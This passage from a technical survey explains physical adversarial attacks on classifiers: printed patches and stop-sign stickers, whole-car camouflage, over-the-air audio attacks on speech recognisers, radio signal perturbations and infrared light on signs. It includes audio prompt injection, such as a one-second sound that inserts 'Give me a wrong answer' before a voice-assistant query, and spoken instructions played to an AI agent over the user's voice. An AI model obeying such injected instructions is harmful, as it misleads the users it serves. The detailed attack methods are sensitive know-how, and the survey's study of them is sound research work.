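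- View B has $w = (-2, 3)$, so the score is $0.9 - 2d_1 + 3d_2$.

To fool view A alone, the attacker lowers $d_1$ and raises $d_2$. If each changes by $\epsilon$, the score drops by $5\epsilon$, so a change just above 0.18 per value is enough. But the same change raises the score in view B from 0.9 to about 1.8, which makes the correct label there more secure.

The object fools the model from both views only if both scores are negative. Adding the two conditions gives $1.8 + d_1 + d_2 < 0$, so at least one of the values must drop by more than 0.9. Lowering both by just over 0.9 works, but that is five times the change needed for view A alone.

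EOT finds this solution by averaging the two weight vectors. The average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the attacker lowers both values. The components on which the views disagree mostly cancel, leaving only a weak common direction. The attacker has to make a large change in that direction, which people are more likely to notice.

Athalye and colleagues found in their experiments that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger change. The average visible change per pixel was about 100 times as large for their 3D objects as for their flat images, though the two tests differed in more than the range of views. If the range is too wide, no change is enough. For instance, if $T$ includes replacing every pixel with a random value, the attacker can't affect the result by changing the pattern.

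Shrestha and colleagues measured how much less effective a patch on a vehicle's roof becomes when it must work from many views. They attacked a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. When they optimised a separate patch for each of 24 aerial pictures, with no limits on colour, the model missed an average of 47% of the vehicle pixels outside the patch. A single patch that had to work for every vehicle, height and position made it miss only 6.5%. With the constraints needed for printing, the figures fell to 26.2% and 3.0%. A picture in which a patch hides an entire car may therefore show only what is possible when the attacker knows that exact picture in advance.

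### Printable colours and coarse patterns

In 2016, before EOT, Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. According to Athalye and colleagues, the attacker collected a set of photos and found one pattern that minimised the loss over all of them. Like EOT, this method averages over pictures, but the photos were real and all taken head-on. Pose, distance and lighting varied little, so the experiment did not show whether an attack could keep working as a car approached.

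The eyeglasses work also introduced two penalties that are still in wide use. One keeps the colours printable. Let $R$ be the set of colours in the pattern and $P$ the set of colours that the printer can produce. The non-printability score is

$$\mathrm{NPS} = \sum_{r \in R} \; \prod_{p \in P} |r - p|.$$

A colour's score is the product of its distances from each printable colour, so a colour that matches any of them adds nothing to the total. Suppose a printer can make only black (0) and white (1). White scores 0, a light grey of 0.9 scores $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and a middle grey of 0.5 scores 0.25. Minimising the score pushes each colour towards one the printer can make.

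The score depends on having the right list $P$ of printable colours. Researchers have usually used a fixed, generic list, but Shrestha and colleagues measured their printer's colours and found them about 46% less saturated than the requested ones. Using the measured colours helped against some models and hurt against others. To find out why, they optimised eleven more patches, but neither the saturation nor the number of inks explained the effect. Three random palettes with the same number of colours, the same lightness and similar saturation, but different hues, gave success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. The team ran the optimisation only once per palette and tested one model, so small differences may be chance. The spread still suggests that using a generic list can make a printed attack seem stronger or weaker than it is.

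Athalye and colleagues used a 3D printer whose colours varied from one print to the next, so no fixed list of colours would have been right. Instead, they included random colour errors in $T$ and looked for a pattern that worked despite them. The two-view example suggests that tolerating these errors requires larger changes, and they expected that a more accurate printer, or a better model of it, would have allowed smaller ones.

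The other penalty, total variation, discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, compute it as a sum over all pixels of the patch:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \sqrt{h^2 + v^2},$$

where $h$ is the difference between a pixel and its neighbour in the next column, and $v$ the difference between it and its neighbour in the next row. Smoothness matters because of the effect that Lu and colleagues had observed: from further away, a camera averages out fine detail, while broad areas of colour survive.

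Too much smoothing also weakens an attack. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) optimised patches with different weights on the smoothness term. Patches made without the term lowered the detector's confidence that a vehicle was present by 33%, and those made with a moderate weight lowered it by 81%. The highest weight lowered it by only 47%, because it made the patch almost a single colour. The tests were digital, but the software scaled and rotated each patch and resized the picture, which is enough to damage fine detail.

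A total variation penalty favours gradual colour transitions, but a sharp border between two large areas of colour also remains clear from a distance. Bagley and colleagues therefore grouped a patch's pixels into regions of uniform colour and optimised the colours and borders together. They report that this improved the attack in both digital and physical tests.

### Stickers on a stop sign

On a real road, the attacker controls only the sign, and the background behind it changes as the car moves. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, dealt with this by using a mask, a grid with ones where the pattern may go and zeros elsewhere. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, solves

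$$\min_{\delta} \; \lambda \lVert K \cdot \delta \rVert_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[ J\big(x_i + t_i(K \cdot \delta),\, y^*\big)\Big],$$

where $K$ is the mask, $\delta$ the change to the sign and $J$ the loss for the target label $y^*$. Each $x_i$ is a picture of a stop sign, and $t_i$ shifts and distorts the pattern to match the position of the sign in that picture. Some of the pictures are real photos from different distances and angles, and others include simulated changes such as cropping and brightness. The real photos capture effects that a simulator might miss. Athalye and colleagues objected that taking so many photos is expensive, and that the method has no clear extension to 3D objects.

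The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes two versions of the attack. In the poster version, the mask covers the entire sign, and the attacker pastes a full-size print over the sign. In the sticker version, the mask leaves only a few small areas. To find good places for the stickers, Eykholt and colleagues first optimised the changes over the entire sign, with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. They then placed the mask where the changes were concentrated and optimised again. They also shaped some stickers like graffiti, which people tend to ignore.

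The researchers tested the signs on a classifier they had trained on 17 types of US road sign. They photographed each sign from 15 positions, at distances from 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. The classifier labelled a stop sign with black and white stickers "speed limit 45" from all 15 positions. When they filmed the same sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour, the classifier gave that label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Graffiti-like stickers that spelled words worked from 10 of the 15 positions. Against a second classifier, a set of stickers similar to the black and white ones worked from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the video frames. The first classifier recognised the control, a stop sign without stickers, every time.

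This is stronger evidence about distance than the turtle, because the camera's distance varied eightfold. But the researchers cropped every photo by hand, so the sign was always well centred. When they cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the share of pictures given the target label fell to 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other. At least 90% of the pictures still got a wrong label. The researchers also had full access to both classifiers.

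A detector has to find the sign as well as classify it. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu's team replied in a second paper that the best detectors of the time still recognised the altered stop signs. But by December 2017, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry had themselves made physical objects that fooled both Faster R-CNN and YOLO, although the objects needed large changes. Eykholt's team also extended RP2 to YOLO. A later section covers whether such a sign changes what a complete car does.

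Also in 2017, Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch, which is not tied to a particular object. As Athalye and colleagues explain, Brown's team used EOT to make a small printed image that an attacker can add to any scene to produce a chosen label. The patch needs a strong pattern to work against many backgrounds, but the attacker can make it in advance without a photo of the target scene.

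Later work on road signs tries to make attacks easier to carry out and harder to notice. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) looks for plain black or white stickers that work on many different signs, so the attacker does not have to design a new set for each. *The Outline of Deception* restricts its patches to the rim of a sign, because drivers look at the number or arrow in the middle, and penalises differences in colour and texture between the patch and the sign. It reports success rates of up to 90%, but acknowledges that patches are usually most effective when they cover the main symbol, where people notice them most.

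### Cloth, curves and whole vehicles

A patch on a shirt stretches and folds as the wearer moves, so an attacker adds such distortions to the conditions that EOT samples. Bagley and colleagues list several that researchers have used, including artificial creases, missing pieces and thin-plate splines, which bend a flat image smoothly like a sheet of thin metal. Some researchers cover a 3D model of a garment with a repeating pattern, so that any visible part of the garment contains some of the pattern.

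A flat patch on a car's bonnet is useless when the camera is behind the car, so camouflage covers the entire body. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, optimised such a pattern in a driving simulator under four kinds of lighting, at distances from 5 to 40 metres and from viewpoints all around the car. For each picture, they recorded the car's position and the lighting, rendered the car with the current pattern, and inserted the rendered car back into the scene.

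Ordinary rendering software assigns each pixel at an edge either to the car or to the background, so the pixel can switch abruptly from one to the other. An abrupt switch has no useful gradient. Liu and colleagues' renderer makes the switch gradual, so the gradient passes through.

The smoothness penalty can also erase parts of the pattern that the camera can't see. Each picture shows only part of the car, and the hidden part gets no gradient from the detector, but the penalty still acts on it. While the camera is on the right, the pattern on the left door gradually disappears. Liu and colleagues fixed this by freezing hidden parts during each update. They also blanked out random blocks of the pattern during optimisation, which stops the attack from depending on one small area that a tree or another car might cover. Freezing hidden parts raised the success rate by about 9 percentage points,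 and the random blanking raised it by about 6.

The team tested the pattern on a 1:18 scale model of the car and counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence fell below 50%. They give results for the four detectors used to design the pattern and for two groups of detectors with different architectures.

| Detectors | Success in the simulator | Success on the scale model |
|---|---|---|
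| Used to design the pattern | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Convolutional networks | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Vision transformers | 80.0% | 70.6% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop of about ten points mainly to differences between the simulated scenes and the places where they photographed the model. In the simulator, leaving out the smoothness term caused a larger drop of between 13 and 14 points.

A scale model reproduces the geometry of a full-sized car well. An object's size in a picture depends on its length divided by its distance, so a 1:18 model one metre away looks as large as the real car does from 18 metres. But Shrestha and colleagues caution about their own tests with toy vehicles that scaling does not reproduce a real vehicle's surface finish, the air between it and the camera, or the camera's movement. The ten-point drop is therefore evidence about small models, and the drop for a full-sized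 car outdoors might be larger or smaller.

### Where the simulated conditions miss the real ones

An object optimised with EOT may fail under conditions outside the chosen distribution. Shrestha and colleagues optimised their roof patch for cameras within 8 degrees of straight overhead and then tested it in simulation from other angles. The patch succeeded against one of its target models in 28.9% of cases within 10 degrees of overhead, 4.0% between 40 and 50 degrees, and none beyond 60 degrees.

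Including a condition in the optimisation doesn't ensure success either. The same patch was optimised on pictures from the full range of heights. Seen from nearly straight above, it worked in 69.1% of cases from 19 to 30 metres up but in only 3.6% from 50 to 63 metres, where the camera could no longer resolve enough of the pattern. Nine years after Lu and colleagues' paper, distance still explains much of why attacks succeed or fail. The objection describes many individual attacks, but the turtle and the stop sign show that changing viewing conditions don't protect classifiers in general.

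Simulations also tend to place the pattern too precisely. Woo and Lee compared a patch on a car's roof with a set of strips on the ground around three sides of the car. In digital tests, the strips lowered the detector's confidence by 85.5% and the roof patch by 72.6%. Once printed, the roof patch worked better. In views of a side street from about 40 metres up, the detector kept 20% to 34% of its normal confidence with the roof patch, but 43% and 75% in two tests with the strips. The roof patch moves with the car, but Woo and Lee explain that the strips only work in the right position relative to it, so small placement errors, shadows and changes of viewpoint disrupt their effect.

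That explanation is plausible, but the reversal is less clear-cut than it looks. The roof patch was already slightly stronger in the digital tests when judged by overall detection accuracy instead of confidence. It reduced accuracy from 56.2% to 6.0%, while the strips reduced it to 7.5%. The table of printed results also credits an earlier study by Du and colleagues from 2022, and has no random patch as a control. In the digital tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered the detector's confidence by 29%.

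Simulating more kinds of conditions is a natural remedy, but whether simulated weather helps is still an open question. Woo and Lee added rain, snow, fog and other effects during optimisation and concluded that this did not help. The patches reduced the detector's confidence less than those optimised without weather, even in test pictures with simulated weather. They suggest that strong effects such as fog hide the patch and make the gradients inconsistent. But by their own figures for detection accuracy, the patches trained with weather were stronger in every comparison.

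An attacker can compensate for an inaccurate simulator by sampling a wider range of conditions. Athalye and colleagues called their model of rendering and photography crude, yet their turtle fooled the classifier under very different lighting. An attacker can instead measure the real printer, camera and scene. This allows a narrower range and a less visible pattern, but may make the attack depend on that equipment.

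Physical tests can also leave out part of the channel. To compare patches fairly, Bagley and colleagues displayed them on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures. This let them repeat a test with the same pose, position and angle, and avoided differences between prints. Because the patches weren't printed, the results show how well a patch works at different distances and viewing angles, but not how well it works when printed.

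EOT also applies to attacks with sound or radio, where the attacker replaces the renderer with a simulation of a room or a radio link.

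## Attacks sent through the air as sound or radio

An attacker with a loudspeaker or radio transmitter adds a signal to whatever else reaches the sensor, whereas a sticker hides what it covers. Walls, distance and equipment change the added signal on the way, so the attacker has to design it to work in the form that reaches the sensor, which may differ a lot from what they send.

### What a room does to a sound

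Sound from a loudspeaker reaches a microphone directly first, then as weaker echoes from walls and furniture. If the loudspeaker plays one very short click, the microphone records a series of clicks, called the room impulse response. This response depends on the room and on where the loudspeaker and microphone are.

A longer sound is a row of clicks of different strengths, each with its own echoes. Adding them all up is called convolution. If $s[n]$ is the $n$-th sample of the sound and $r[k]$ is the strength of the copy that arrives $k$ samples late, the microphone records

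$$(s * r)[n] = \sum_{k} r[k]\, s[n-k].$$

For example, take a sound of three samples, 4, 2 and −2, in a room with a single echo that is half as strong and arrives two samples late:

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sound | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Echo | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Recording | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The echo cancels the third sample. If the echo arrived one sample late instead of two, the recording would be 4, 4, −1, −1. Speech recognisers commonly use 16,000 samples a second, and sound travels about 2 centimetres between samples. Moving the loudspeaker by a hand's width can therefore shift an echo by several samples.

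When an attacker plays a sound $\delta$ while someone else produces the speech $s$, the microphone records

$$m = r_1 * s + r_2 * \delta + n,$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the room's responses for the two positions and $n$ is background noise. An attacker who plays a complete recording, with the change already mixed in, has only one response to deal with. In both cases, convolution consists only of multiplying and adding, so the gradient passes back through it as easily as through the picture of an object in a fixed pose. The attacker can use EOT with rooms in place of viewpoints.

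The simulation usually includes three other effects. Loudspeakers and microphones weaken very low and very high frequencies, which a filter can imitate. The software adds random numbers to simulate background noise. The attacker doesn't know exactly when the recording will start, so the software puts a random length of silence before and after the sound.

### Hidden voice commands and early attacks

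In 2016, Carlini and colleagues made "hidden voice commands", spoken commands distorted into noise that people could hear but hardly understand. Speech recognisers of the time first reduced a sound to a compact set of features, and many different sounds have nearly the same features. The team could therefore distort a command while keeping its features close to the original's. Phones carried out some of these commands when a loudspeaker played them.

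Two years later, Carlini and Wagner made small changes to ordinary recordings so that a recogniser transcribed them as a sentence the attacker chose. This worked only when the file went straight into the recogniser, but others soon built versions that still worked when played aloud, including songs that carried commands. According to *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026), most early attacks were fitted to one particular recording and had to line up with it sample by sample, so they could not be used against a person speaking live.

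A transcript can be partly wrong, so researchers often report the word error rate. With $S$ wrong words, $D$ missing words, $I$ extra words and a correct text of $N$ words, it is

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

If a recogniser turns "turn on the light" into "turn off light", one of the four words is wrong and another is missing, so the word error rate is 50%. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds many words.

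### One attack for 700 rooms

Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, tried to make a recording that a recogniser would transcribe as a chosen sentence after playback in an unknown room. The software generated more than 700 box-shaped rooms with a sofa and a curtain, varying the positions of the walls, loudspeaker and microphone. At each step, the attack added up the losses from all the rooms and followed the gradient of the sum, whereas EOT usually samples a few conditions per step.

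The attack also tried to stay inaudible. A loud tone makes it hard to hear quieter tones of similar frequency, an effect called masking. From the original recording $x$, the software calculated a threshold $M$ for each moment and frequency, below which people should not hear an added sound. The loss was

$$L(\delta) = L_{\mathrm{CTC}}(x + \delta) + \lambda\, \big\lVert \max(0,\, F(\delta) - M) \big\rVert_2.$$

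The first term is low when the recogniser gives the target sentence a high probability, regardless of how the words line up with the sound in time. In the second term, $F(\delta)$ is the strength of the added sound at each frequency, and only the parts above the threshold count. The software started with $\lambda = 0$ and raised it each time the recogniser produced the target sentence in all the rooms.

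Protopopov then played each attack ten times through a portable loudspeaker and recorded it with a laptop. The table gives the results for $\lambda = 0.15$. The error rate is measured against the attacker's target sentence, so a lower rate means a more successful attack.

| Effects simulated | Exact matches in 10 playbacks | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 9% |
| All except loudspeaker and microphone response | 2 | 20% |
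| All except time shifts | 1 | 24% |
| All except rooms | 0 | 87% |

With only ten playbacks each, the difference between four matches and two could be chance. The effect of the rooms is much clearer, because hardly any target words were recognized without the rooms.

With $\lambda = 0$, the full attack never produced an exact match in the real room and had a word error rate of 44%, although the procedure raised $\lambda$ only after success in every simulated room. Surprisingly, trying to hide the sound made the attack work better, perhaps partly because the run with masking took 11.5 hours and the run without it took one. Even with masking, people still heard noise in the recording, and the optimisation became too slow to get anywhere near the goal of $\lambda = 1$.

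### Attacks on live speech

GhostPrefix needs no recording of the victim. It is a sound of about one second that the attacker plays just before someone speaks or during a pause. The attacker optimises a single sound $\delta$ for everything that people might say afterwards:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\, \mathbb{E}_{x} \Big[ L\big(f(t(\delta) \oplus x),\, y\big) \Big].$$

Here $t$ is a random combination of room, filter, noise and silence, $x$ is a random piece of speech, $\oplus$ joins two sounds end to end, $f$ is the recogniser and $y$ is the transcript the attacker wants. The room effects came from 271 impulse responses that other researchers had measured.

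One second of sound can affect a much longer transcript because many recognisers use the words they have already written to predict the next one. In one version of the attack, the recogniser writes the attacker's phrase and then transcribes the real speech correctly. In another, it writes the attacker's sentence and then the marker that ends a transcript, so none of the real speech is transcribed.

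Liu and colleagues tested the first version in two rooms and a car. The table shows how often the attacker's phrase appeared at the start of the transcript, for the smaller of two versions of OpenAI's Whisper and for a recogniser from Meta's Omnilingual family. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times the power.

| Place | Background noise | Whisper | Omnilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 42 dB | 92% | 95% |
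| Apartment | 60 dB | 90% | 92% |
| Car, engine off | 46 dB | 97% | 100% |
| Car, idling | 50 dB | 100% | 97% |
| Car, 40 to 50 mph | 66 dB | 83% | 77% |

The team had not optimised the attack for cars or road noise, so an attacker who recorded road noise beforehand could probably do better at speed. But the setup also helped the attacker, because the team had full access to both recognisers and, indoors, placed the loudspeaker only 20 centimetres from the laptop that recorded the speech. Each figure for the car comes from 30 recordings made with a single speech clip. The team also tried the attack on five people who spoke freely, including non-native speakers of English, and reports that it worked on all of them.

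GhostPrefix imperfectly resembles a phone notification or a car horn. Listeners gave the attacks average ratings between 2.4 and 2.9 on a 1-to-5 scale of naturalness, compared with 4.1 for real background sounds.

In one demonstration, someone asked a voice assistant for the capital of the United States. The attack inserted "Give me a wrong answer" before the question, and the assistant named Albuquerque. Zoom's simultaneous transcription contained only the question. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack is hard to notice. A simpler explanation is that the attack didn't work on Zoom's recogniser, which they had not built it to fool.

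An attacker can also use ordinary speech. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tested attacks in which a loudspeaker played spoken instructions to an AI agent over the user's own speech. The attacks could work across the range of distances tested, though the signal generally weakened with distance. The model may recognize every word correctly and still follow instructions from the wrong person.

### Changing the voice instead of adding noise

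Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, got good results after playback without simulating any rooms. Their attack doesn't add a separate sound to the recording. A neural network $E$ first turns the speech $x$ into features that describe how it sounds and which speech sounds it contains. The attacker changes the features slightly, and a second network $V$, called a vocoder, turns them back into audio:

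$$x_{adv} = V\big(E(x) + \delta\big), \qquad \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{\lVert E(x) \rVert} \le 0.1.$$

The attacker optimises $\delta$ to lower the probability that Whisper assigns to the correct transcript. Because the vocoder can only produce speech-like sound, the altered audio sounds like the same words spoken slightly differently. Volunteers who transcribed the altered files had a word error rate of 5.5%.

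For the physical test, the team played 100 English utterances from three speakers through a loudspeaker indoors and recorded them with smartphones that faced the loudspeaker. The recogniser's word error rate was 7.45% for the replayed clean speech, so playback alone did little harm. The rate was 78.23% for the replayed attacks. On audio files, the attack had reached 75.4% with a different set of utterances, so there is no sign that playback weakened it.

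The physical test did not include a control using speech that went through both networks without an adversarial change. In a digital test, such speech had an error rate of only 6.6%, so the networks probably did not cause the errors in the physical test. Liao and colleagues call the experiment preliminary because it covered few speakers, devices and acoustic conditions.

The attack also has an easier goal than Protopopov's, since any wrong words count as success, while Protopopov needed one exact sentence. In this respect it is more like the fast method in Kurakin and colleagues' printing experiment, which kept more of its effect when photographed than the targeted attack did. The easier goal may also explain why the attack transfers fairly well. The same files, made with a small version of Whisper, gave word error rates of 53% on a large version and about 40% on two recognisers of a different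 design.

### Sounds other than speech

Some classifiers detect sounds such as gunshots, sirens or breaking glass. Many build on CLAP, a family of public models that link sounds to text descriptions. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) used four public CLAP models as surrogates and never queried the systems they attacked. They compared two methods, one that makes small changes to existing recordings and one that generates new sounds of the same kind. To make a classifier label a meow as a gunshot, for instance, the second method generates new meows and steers them towards whatever CLAP associates with gunshots. Two other sound models check that the result still counts as a meow.

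The team played both kinds of attack on a noisy Hollywood street and in a parked SUV, with the microphone 18 inches from the loudspeaker. The hardest target was Audio Flamingo 2, whose sound encoder shares no parameters with the surrogates. On the street, with a phone as the microphone, it gave the attacker's chosen label to 18% to 19% of the generated sounds. For existing recordings with small changes, the rate was between 1.25% and 11.8%. These rates are low, but the model labels only 40% to 49% of clean audio files correctly.

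The attacks also worked when played in the car, but the engine was off and the windows were closed, so the test is weak evidence of how they would perform in a moving vehicle. GhostPrefix, an attack on speech recognition, was 14 percentage points less successful against Whisper in a car traveling at 40 to 50 miles per hour than in a parked car with the engine off.

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) exploit the fact that speech translation models sometimes turn pure music into sentences. They used a music generator to compose pieces that a model would translate as a sentence of their choice, and simulated playback during the optimisation. An attacker could play such a piece as background music at an international conference.

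### Protecting speech from transcription

People can use the same methods to keep software from transcribing their own conversations. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents AudioShield, a program meant to stop eavesdroppers from transcribing calls. Like Liao and colleagues' attack, it converts speech into features, changes the features and converts them back into audio. But it applies the same few precomputed changes to everything the user says, because optimising a new one for each sentence would take too long during a call. The team optimised these changes on an old open-source recogniser and relied on them to transfer to the unknown one that an eavesdropper might use.

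AudioShield included 615 measured room impulse responses to make its protection survive playback. The researchers played ten protected clips to each of three commercial voice assistants from 10, 20 and 50 centimetres away. A clip counted as protected if at least half the characters in the transcript were wrong. AudioShield protected 62 of 90 clips (69%), ranging from 12 of 30 for one assistant to 28 of 30 for another. The researchers counted the best of three playbacks for each clip, so a single playback would probably protect fewer.

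The program did better in its intended use, with 35 successes in 40 tests against four commercial transcription services. In that setup, the program alters the speech after the user's microphone picks it up, then passes it to the calling software through a virtual microphone. The altered speech never has to travel through a room, so the user has almost as much control as an impostor with a virtual camera.

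The protection delayed the speech by about 0.4 seconds, and listeners rated the sound quality 3.1 out of 5 on average. An eavesdropper can also keep the recording and try a better recogniser later, or listen to it themselves, because the person at the other end of the call must be able to understand it.

### Radio: fooling a modulation classifier

A radio transmitter encodes data by varying a wave's strength, phase or frequency, and the scheme it uses is called its modulation. One scheme switches between two opposite phases to send one bit at a time, and another uses four phases to send two bits at a time. A receiver that doesn't know the scheme can use a neural network to recognise it. The network in the studies below receives 128 complex numbers and chooses among 11 types of modulation. Each number's size gives the wave's strength at one moment, and its angle gives the phase.

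Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, added adversarial perturbations directly to these numbers. Because people don't look at radio signals, they judged whether a perturbation was too small to notice by comparing its power with that of the noise every receiver picks up. When the two were equal, the classifier got every signal wrong. They also made a universal perturbation, which works on many signals. With a tenth of the signal's power, it halved the classifier's accuracy. Jamming, in which the attacker transmits random noise, did much less damage at the same power.

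These results assume direct input access. A real attacker has to transmit the perturbation, and Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, describe what the receiver gets as

$$r = H_t\, x + H_a\, \delta + n, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 \le P_{\max}.$$

Here $x$ is the transmitter's signal, $\delta$ is the attacker's perturbation, and $n$ is noise. $H_t$ and $H_a$ are the channels, or paths, from the transmitter and the attacker to the receiver. The formula is close to the one for sound, but each channel multiplies every number in the signal by a single complex number $h$ instead of adding echoes. This changes the wave's strength and phase.

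The power budget $P_{\max}$ limits the perturbation, as $\epsilon$ does for images. It keeps the attack hard to detect and saves energy. Without it, an attacker could drown out the signal.

The change of phase can ruin an attack even if the perturbation arrives at full strength. Suppose that adding 1 to one of the numbers in the signal would mislead the classifier most, so the attacker transmits a 1:

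- If $h = 1$, it arrives as 1 and has its full effect.
- If $h = i$, a quarter turn, it arrives as $i$, at a right angle to the useful direction. A small change in that direction has almost no effect.
- If $h = -1$, a half turn, it arrives as −1 and makes the classifier more certain of the right answer.

An attacker who knows $h$ can correct for this by multiplying the perturbation by the complex conjugate of $h$, which has the same size and the opposite angle. For $h = i$ and a perturbation of $1$, the attacker sends $-i$, which arrives as $i \times (-i) = 1$.

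### Fading and how to spend the power

Radio waves also take several paths to a receiver. The copies strengthen one another where they arrive in step and partly cancel where they arrive out of step. These changes in signal strength, called fading, may make some parts of a perturbation arrive much weaker than others.

Dividing the perturbation by the channel gives the receiver exactly the intended shape, but it uses most of the power where the channel is weakest. Suppose that two numbers in the signal matter equally, with channel strengths of 1 and 0.1, and the attacker has a total power of 1. Dividing by the channel means sending about 0.1 and 0.995, which both arrive as about 0.1, for a total effect of about 0.2. Multiplying by the conjugate means sending about 0.995 and 0.1, which arrive as about 0.995 and 0.01, for a total effect of about 1. The second method distorts the shape of the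 perturbation but is five times as effective.

Kim and colleagues found the same order in their simulations. At low power, a perturbation that ignored the channel had little more effect than no attack. Dividing by the channel performed worse than multiplying by its conjugate.

### One receiver or several

Two receivers in different places have different channels to the attacker. In the example above, a perturbation of 1 has its full effect on a receiver with $h = 1$ and almost none on a receiver with $h = i$. Kim and colleagues simulated two receivers and found that a perturbation fitted to the first had no effect on the second. The two classifiers had also been trained on different data, so the channel was not the only difference.

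To fool both receivers with one transmission, the attacker can look for a compromise. In the example, sending $(1 - i)/\sqrt{2}$ uses the same power as before and has 71% of the full effect on each receiver. Getting the full effect on both requires double the power, just as an object that must fool a model from several views needs a larger change. If the second receiver had $h = -1$ instead, any number that helped against one receiver would hurt against the other, so no compromise would exist. A real perturbation has 128 numbers, which usually makes a compromise easier to find.

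Kim and colleagues' broadcast attack computes the compromise from the gradients at all the receivers:

$$\delta \propto -\sum_{i} w_i\, H_i^{*}\, \nabla L_i.$$

$L_i$ is the loss for the attacker's target label at receiver $i$, $H_i^{*}$ is the conjugate of the channel to that receiver, and $w_i$ is the weight given to that receiver. The attacker then scales the result to fit the power budget. This method worked better at every power level than adding up perturbations computed separately for each receiver. When one receiver tended to have a stronger channel than the other, giving that receiver less weight worked best.

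### What the attacker has to know

The strongest of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the classifier, the channel and the exact signal that the receiver is about to get. They also assume perfect synchronisation, so that each sample of the perturbation lines up with the signal sample it was computed for. In practice, an attacker could not meet all these conditions for a signal they have not yet received.

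A universal perturbation removes some of these requirements because it doesn't depend on the signal. Sadeghi and Larsson found that theirs worked almost as well when it started at a random point, so the attacker doesn't need to synchronise it with the signal. It also worked about as well when they built it on a surrogate with a different structure. However, their tests left out the channel between the attacker and the receiver. Kim and colleagues included a channel and assumed the attacker knew only its statistics. At high power, a perturbation built on a surrogate with a different structure then did little better than one that ignored the channel.

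Knowing the channel helped the attacker more than knowing the signal. A universal perturbation made from 40 earlier signals, with exact knowledge of the channel, worked better than attacks made with knowledge of the exact signal but only the channel's statistics. But the channel is hard for an attacker to measure if the receiver never transmits.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs*, Sinha and Soysal (2023) trained a neural network, with only statistical knowledge of the channel, to generate perturbations that work across many random channels and look like ordinary noise. The network produces a new perturbation for each transmission, so a defender can't learn to recognise and subtract a fixed pattern. The attack needed about half the power of earlier methods (3 decibels less) for the same effect, but the attacker still had to know the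 classifier and its training data.

All three radio studies are simulations, although two of them describe their attacks as "over-the-air". Their evidence is comparable to that from the simulated turtle, not the printed one. Their equations leave out at least one difficulty that a test with real transmitters would add. No two radios run at exactly the same frequency, so the phase difference between attacker and receiver keeps drifting. If the frequencies differ by 100 hertz, the phase difference goes through a full turn every 10 milliseconds, and a perturbation that starts with the right phase will have the opposite phase 5 milliseconds later.

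## Light, lenses and exposure: attacks on what a camera records

An attacker can make a camera-based classifier misidentify a stop sign without putting anything on the sign. They can change the light that falls on the sign, tamper with the camera's lens, shine light into the lens, or exploit the way the camera times its exposures. Each approach requires access to a different place, and some are much easier to notice than others.

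| Where the attack acts | What the attacker must reach | What a bystander sees |
|---|---|---|
| Light on the object | A spot with a clear view of the object | A projected pattern or a shadow, but nothing if the light is infrared |
| Surface of the lens | The camera itself, once | A sticker, scratch or piece of tape, on close inspection |
| Light into the lens | A spot from which a beam can hit the lens | A projector, but usually not its narrow beam |
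| Timing of the exposure | A spot facing the camera, or a lamp that lights the scene | A bright lamp, which may flicker too fast to notice |

An attack can exploit the classifier, the camera or both, and the distinction matters because different companies often make the two. A rough test is to show the recorded picture to a person. If the person still sees a stop sign, the classifier has failed. If the person sees no sign, or sees one that isn't there, the camera has recorded something false, and a better classifier can do little about it.

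### Patterns of light on the object

A projector can cast almost any pattern on a sign, but Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues point out in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) that people easily notice the light. A carefully shaped shadow looks more natural but can only darken the sign. A person would still recognise the sign in either picture, so the weakness is in the classifier.

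Zimmer and colleagues used near-infrared light, which image sensors detect but people cannot see. A filter in front of the sensor would block this light, but according to the team, car makers often leave it out because it costs money and makes the camera work less well in the dark.

In their attack, an infrared lamp shines on the sign through a transparent film with small opaque squares. The sign keeps its normal colours where the squares block the infrared light, and the rest of it looks redder to the camera. The team modelled the change as

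$$\mathrm{IR}_c = \mathrm{VIS}_c + \rho_c \, \mathrm{VIS}_r,$$

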